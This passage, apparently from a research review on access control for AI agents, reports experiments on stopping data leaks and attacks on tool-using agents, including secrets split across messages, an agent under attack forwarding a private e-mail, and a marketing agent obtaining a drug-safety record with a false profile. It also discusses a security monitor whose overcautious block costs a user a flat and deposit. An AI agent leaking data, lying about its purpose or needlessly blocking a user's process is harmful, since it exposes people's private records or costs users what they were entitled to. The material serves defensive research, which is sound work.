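In one test, agents handled two similar pieces of sensitive data but were allowed to send only one. A reviewer that judged data by type withheld most of the forbidden values, but it never handled both items in a pair correctly because it also withheld the permitted ones. Zhang and colleagues then attached the permission to the specific item and had ordinary code remove the forbidden value before anything was sent. This version sent the permitted value and withheld the forbidden one about 99% of the time, with no word-for-word leak in 2,304 trials.

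Two other experiments compared systems with and without a particular control:

| Experiment | Control | Prohibited actions carried out | Legitimate work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several messages each contain part of a secret | Reviewing each message separately | 413 of 480 | 459 of 480 |
| | Reviewing the messages together | 0 of 480 | 459 of 480 |
| Tasks with software tools, under attack | None | 21 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
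| | Code that checks each action | 0 of 24 | 21 of 24 |

In the first experiment, better protection did not disadvantage legitimate users. The improvement in the second experiment is partly due to scoring. In one case, both versions created the lunch appointment the user wanted, but the unprotected one also forwarded a private e-mail, so the benchmark counted its task as failed. Each version took exactly the prescribed legitimate action in 5 of 24 runs.

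The results are encouraging for rules about specific items. But Zhang and colleagues constructed the scenarios, and the 99% result doesn't cover paraphrased leaks. In an exploratory test with a Qwen model, the control blocked the attacks but also reduced how much useful work the agent completed. The experiments took the correct permissions as given, so they didn't test whether a requester could gain access by lying about its purpose.

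Bhatia and Neuman look at what happens to a user after a system correctly blocks an action. They argue from an invented example and report no experiment. In the example, a personal assistant pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor stops the process, and the user loses both the flat and the deposit and receives only an error message. A person handling the application could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

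They propose that the system ask the user before stopping a process when doing so would cause an irreversible loss. Where the system can reverse a step, for instance by cancelling a pending payment, the permission itself should include instructions for reversing it. They also suspect that easy reversal would make developers less careful, but nobody has measured this for systems of agents. The example shows that strict rules can do harm besides wrongly blocking requests, but not how often users lose money this way.

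### The best evidence for each attribute

The owner can now match each declared attribute to the strongest evidence available. Even good evidence leaves the owner trusting someone:

| Attribute | Best evidence | Whom the owner still trusts | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A credential based on company documents, from an issuer that is liable for mistakes | The issuer | That the company will behave well or be able to pay damages |
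| Model and code | Attestation from a machine outside the operator's physical control | The chip maker and the cloud company | What the software will do with a given input |
| Handling level | Attested software that limits storage and export, plus an inspection | The same, and the inspector | What happens to copies made elsewhere |
| Jurisdiction | A cloud company's confirmation that the attested machine is in a certain data centre | The cloud company | Where data go after they leave the machine |
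| No training | An attested environment that runs no training program and keeps the text inside | Whoever examined the program | Whether someone trains a model on the results |
| Present purpose | A signed authorisation for a named study, backed by an ethics committee's approval | The operator and the committee | Whether the operator also has another purpose |
| Future use | A contract, marked records and audits | The operator, between audits | Any misuse that leaves no trace |

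Owners need most of this evidence only for their most sensitive records.

### The drug-safety record with better evidence

In Johnson's example, a marketing agent gets a drug-safety record by declaring a false profile. AIngram could prevent most of this by giving the filter a different input. Let e be a profile that contains only values for which the agent has supplied evidence. Any field without evidence gets the most restrictive value, such as level 1 or "marketing". With c for the record, the rule becomes

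> NOTIFY = SEMANTIC and POLICY(e, c) and CURATION

The table applies it to a record with the same terms as before. The research agent belongs to a university hospital that has supplied all the evidence.

| Condition | Record's terms | Evidence required | Marketing agent with a false profile | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling level | 3 or higher | Attested storage software approved for level 3 | Fails | Passes |
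| Direct marketing | Opted out | An approved study and a signed contract | Fails | Passes, on a promise |
| Training | Opted out | An attested environment without a training program | Fails | Passes |
| Scientific use | Allowed | None | Passes | Passes |
| Jurisdiction | EU only | Confirmation of an EU data centre | Fails | Passes |

The marketing agent's operator could rent an attested machine in Frankfurt and install the approved software. The agent would then pass the handling, training and jurisdiction conditions, but it would also actually be following the contributor's terms on all three, at least while the record stays on that machine.

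The direct-marketing condition still depends on a promise. A drug company can supply a real study, ethics approval and a signed contract, and then show the findings to its sales team. Bhatia and Neuman argue that no system should call a person's intent "verified", because nobody can observe it even afterwards. AIngram could follow this advice by showing contributors which conditions an agent has given evidence of meeting and which it has only promised to meet.

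The contributor can then decide how much to release based on that promise. Counts of side effects, worth $50 to the sales team, might need only the $1,000 stake and the 5% chance of discovery. The full text, worth $200, would need a contract with enforceable damages of $4,000, or audits that catch one misuse in five. Once the text leaves the attested machine, the conditions on handling, training and jurisdiction also become promises about the copy.

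Honest users who can't afford this evidence would get only the counts. The contributor could make an exception for an urgent safety warning by sending it to every identified hospital at once and auditing its use later.

For some records, no realistic penalty is large enough to deter misuse. If the full text could earn a drug company $10,000 in extra sales and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty would have to be $200,000 to offset that gain, and an open-source project would struggle to collect that much. The contributor would do better to release only the counts.
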